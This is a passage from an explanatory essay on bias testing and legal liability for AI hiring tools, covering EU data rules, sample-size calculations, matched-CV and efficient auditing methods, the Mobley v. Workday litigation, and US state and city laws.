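The EU has tried to resolve the conflict by law. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations process "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, only on limited grounds. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a European firm can look for a gap between men and women much more easily than for one between ethnic groups. As an exception, Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act let developers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, process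 special categories where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to control access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it afterwards.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider exception as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law. According to a Council of the EU document, the exception would cover providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The National Law Review reported that the EU's two data protection bodies replied in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026.

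The exception is now in a new Article 4a. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk systems must still meet the strict necessity test and all the safeguards. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary of the legislation, describes an exceptional permission for deployers and for providers of other systems. This matters to the recruiter's firm because the firm, not the chatbot's developer, holds the job applications.

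This permission has come before the duty to use it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the same regulation postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. In July, the firm added that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

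Testers can avoid some of the conflict between testing and privacy. Counterfactual tests use invented people, so they don't put anyone's privacy at risk. Meta estimated race from surnames and postcodes, though Guidehouse found that the results changed with how certain the estimates had to be. An employer can also ask applicants for their race on a separate form that neither the recruiter nor the model sees. This gives good data on those who answer, but people who fear discrimination may be the least likely to fill it in.

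### The number of cases a test needs

Small gaps require surprisingly large tests. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true acceptance rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 50% and 48%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 cases per group.

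Now suppose the firm wants to compare every combination of five racial groups, two sexes and three age bands, which makes 30 groups.

| Gap, where the higher rate is 50% | Cases per group | Cases for 30 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 11,550 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 46,800 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 294,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 1,176,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. An employer with 2,000 applicants a year would need 147 years to collect 294,000, even if the applicants were spread evenly over the 30 groups. That total is still too low for comparing all the groups at once, because 30 groups make 435 pairs, and with a 5% risk of error for each pair, about 22 would seem to differ by chance alone.

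Matched CVs considerably reduce the sample needed, because each CV is compared with itself under a different name. Suppose changing the name changes the chatbot's decision on 4% of CVs, favouring one name on 3% and the other on 1%. The gap is again two points, but running about 780 CVs under both names would be enough to detect it. Testing thirty versions of each CV would take 23,400 requests, which a firm could run in a day or so. A model whose answers vary from one run to the next would need more. Error rates can be measured only on real applicants, so they still require the larger samples.

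### Auditing a closed model with fewer questions

Some of the cost comes from asking a model questions that reveal little. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to ask. The method measures how well a model ranks people within each of two groups, for example by how often it gives a nurse a higher "nurse" score than someone who isn't one. It then takes the difference between the two groups' results.

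The auditor asks the audited model a few questions and trains two small stand-in models to reproduce its answers. One shows the largest gap between the groups that fits those answers, and the other shows the smallest, so the true gap probably lies between the two. The auditor then asks the audited model about the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

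On a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed an average of 144 questions to measure the gap to within 0.02. Ordinary sampling, balanced across groups, needed 5,956, or 41 times as many. On a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 questions and ordinary sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. The second result is the better guide to practice, but the gap between men and women in that test was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself.

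The method reduces only the number of questions an auditor must ask. The auditor still needs a large pool of real texts (about 50,000 in each test), with each person's group and the correct answer already recorded, so the method doesn't ease the conflict with privacy. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that a narrow range certifies only one measure on one set of texts at one moment, and that a company could choose to audit only the measures on which it does well.

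### Access for outsiders

Anyone can test a public chatbot with matched CVs, but usually only the employers who pay for hiring software can use it. The lawsuit against Workday shows how hard it is for applicants to get evidence about such software. The applicants suing the company asked the court to make it hand over the data from its bias tests and the records of people who had applied through its platform. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on May 29, 2026.

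Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney–client privilege protected them. Workday's customers controlled the applicants' records, and some of these customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Beeler did order Workday to produce government reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

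Workday can therefore tell the public, as it told HR Dive, that it tests its tools to confirm they don't harm protected groups, while withholding the data from people who say the tools harmed them. One argument for this rule is that companies might test less if opponents could use every result against them. But Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that other companies put their bias testing under lawyers' direction to get the same protection. If many do, less evidence will reach outsiders.

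A legislature could change this by requiring vendors to file their test results with a regulator. Part of Beeler's reasoning was that Workday had not done so, and such a law would remove that ground for secrecy. The court-approved settlement with Meta went further and made results public, which allowed Imana and colleagues to find what the official figures left out.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the question of who decides

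The same case is the main US test of who is liable when a hiring tool discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether Workday, a software vendor, could be liable under US laws against job discrimination. These laws cover employers, employment agencies and any "agent" of an employer. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. But it could be an agent if employers had delegated to it the work of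 rejecting or advancing applicants. The vendor of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing applicants.

Lin gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone from historically Black colleges, and employers buy it without knowing that it does this. The lawyer accepted that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin concluded that it seemed nobody would be liable unless agents were.

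Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not legally the same as intending them, but let the disparate impact claims proceed. To prove those claims, the plaintiffs must identify a specific practice, show a significant disadvantage to a protected group, and show that the practice caused it. In 2024 Mobley only had to make this plausible, and Lin thought that 100 rejections by employers in many industries did so.

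In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Lin ruled in March 2026 that federal age discrimination law covers applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early against the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

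The ruling of June 22, 2026, expanded Workday's potential liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. Lin also let a cancer survivor argue that the tools treated signs such as medical leave as a proxy for illness. The plaintiffs had made two additions without the court's permission, so Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out the theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants.

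On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) relays their claims from Reuters in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. They say that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which may reproduce old biases, that rejections within hours suggest that nobody read the applications, and that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have revealed his race.

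Workday disputes this. In two November 10 filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Recruiters then choose whom to reject. Workday opposes the class action and wants to break up the age group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

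Neither side's public evidence settles the question. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but an employer's simple rule, such as requiring a certificate, could trigger that rejection without AI. A long run of rejections can also be bad luck. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, if each application were independent, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers.

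Workday argues in turn that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that didn't. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their reports can't show whether the features changed anyone's chances. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each employer before and after it switched a feature on. According to Workday, the case data contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age.

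Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if that is true, it may not be enough, because a model can pick up a proxy for those characteristics without being trained to. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. The chatbots that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, the opposite of the bias Mobley alleges, but those chatbots were not Workday's tools.

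### Laws that forbid a result and laws that require a test

Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious US attempt to make companies prevent discrimination. It would have required them to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in jobs, housing, lending and other important decisions, and to run risk management programmes, assess impacts annually and notify consumers. According to LawFuel, industry opposition led the state to delay the act from February to June 2026. The legislature replaced it that May, so the duty of care never took effect.

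Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut instead bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, under a state law known as SB 5 that has been in effect since October 1, 2026. Applicants must still prove that discrimination took place, and removing this defence doesn't give them any new evidence.

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers screen people with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has compared the tool's selection rates by sex and race within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law sets no pass mark and leaves out age and disability, so an audit under it would not have helped the 15,000 people in the Workday age claim. It allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the city was barely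 enforcing it. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The federal government has meanwhile retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement the lowest priority, arguing that it pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which the order can't repeal, so private suits like Mobley's can continue. Disparate impact is the most natural legal route for complaints about AI because software has no motives and its makers seldom intend to discriminate. Applicants now have to pursue these claims largely without federal help.

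The difficulty raised in the order is real. Xiang observes that the Supreme Court has moved towards the view that the law should forbid any classification by race, even to undo past injustice, and warns that many proposed corrections, such as different score thresholds for different groups, might be illegal. A developer that finds a gap between groups risks a disparate impact claim if it leaves the gap alone, and a disparate treatment claim if it closes the gap by adding points for one group. Xiang fears that this gives companies a reason not to look for such gaps.

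Concept erasure is easier to defend than group thresholds, because it applies the same calculation to every applicant without using the applicant's race. The developer uses race only to find the direction to remove. A strict court might object even to that, but it would then have to explain how anyone could stop a model from using race without first finding where the model represents it. The use of college references described by Kleinberg and colleagues is harder to defend, because the program interprets the same letter differently depending on the pupil's race.

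### Developers and deployers

Laws that place the whole duty to prevent bias on one company don't reflect how bias arises. Only the developer can change a model's training or edit its activations, and it can spread the cost of a large test over thousands of customers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If each had to test for every small gap itself, most would have too few applicants, and they would all repeat the same work. A single flaw could also affect many of those employers at once, which is the danger of algorithmic monoculture.

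But a developer can't test every use. Karvonen and Marks made racial gaps appear and disappear by changing the text around a CV, and the employer writes that text. The employer also chooses the job requirements, the share of applicants to interview and whether anyone reads the rejected CVs. If a recruiter tells a chatbot to reject people with employment gaps, the developer isn't at fault.

Each party should therefore be responsible for what it controls. The developer should answer for bias that appears when customers use a product as the developer recommends, and should give them what they need to test it, including notice of changes. The employer should answer for its own instructions and for the final decision. An applicant should be able to bring a claim against both, because she can't see which of them caused the problem and each has a reason to blame the other. Lin's reading of the law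 comes close to this, since it leaves employers responsible for hiring and makes the vendor responsible too when it has taken over part of the work.

This division is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The developer of an ordinary chatbot never agreed to screen anyone, but if the recruiter pastes CVs into it, the chatbot does much more than Lin's spreadsheet. The EU's AI Act addresses some of these cases by giving the provider's duties to a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as ranking applicants. That is fair to the developer, but a small firm can hardly meet those duties without the developer's help. A developer that markets its chatbot to recruiters has less excuse for leaving the testing to them.

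### Checks after updates

A test result describes only the version of the system that was tested. An annual audit like New York's can be out of date within weeks, because developers replace models and employers rewrite prompts. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding a single line to the prompt about interviewing the top 10% brought back a gap between groups.

Testing with matched CVs costs less than comparing what happened to real applicants, so the recruiter's firm could do it more often. It could run a few hundred matched CVs whenever the model, the prompt or the job description changes, and hold back the new version if a gap appears between groups. It should replace some of the CVs each time, in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones. Once a year it could compare what happened to real applicants, pooling its figures with those of other employers that use the same product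 if its own numbers are too small.

It should also keep the old versions, or at least each prompt, setting and decision. The classes proposed in the Workday case cover six years of applications, and Workday added two of the three challenged features only after buying HiredScore in 2024. An applicant rejected in 2021 needs evidence about the software the employer used then, which a test of the current product can't supply.
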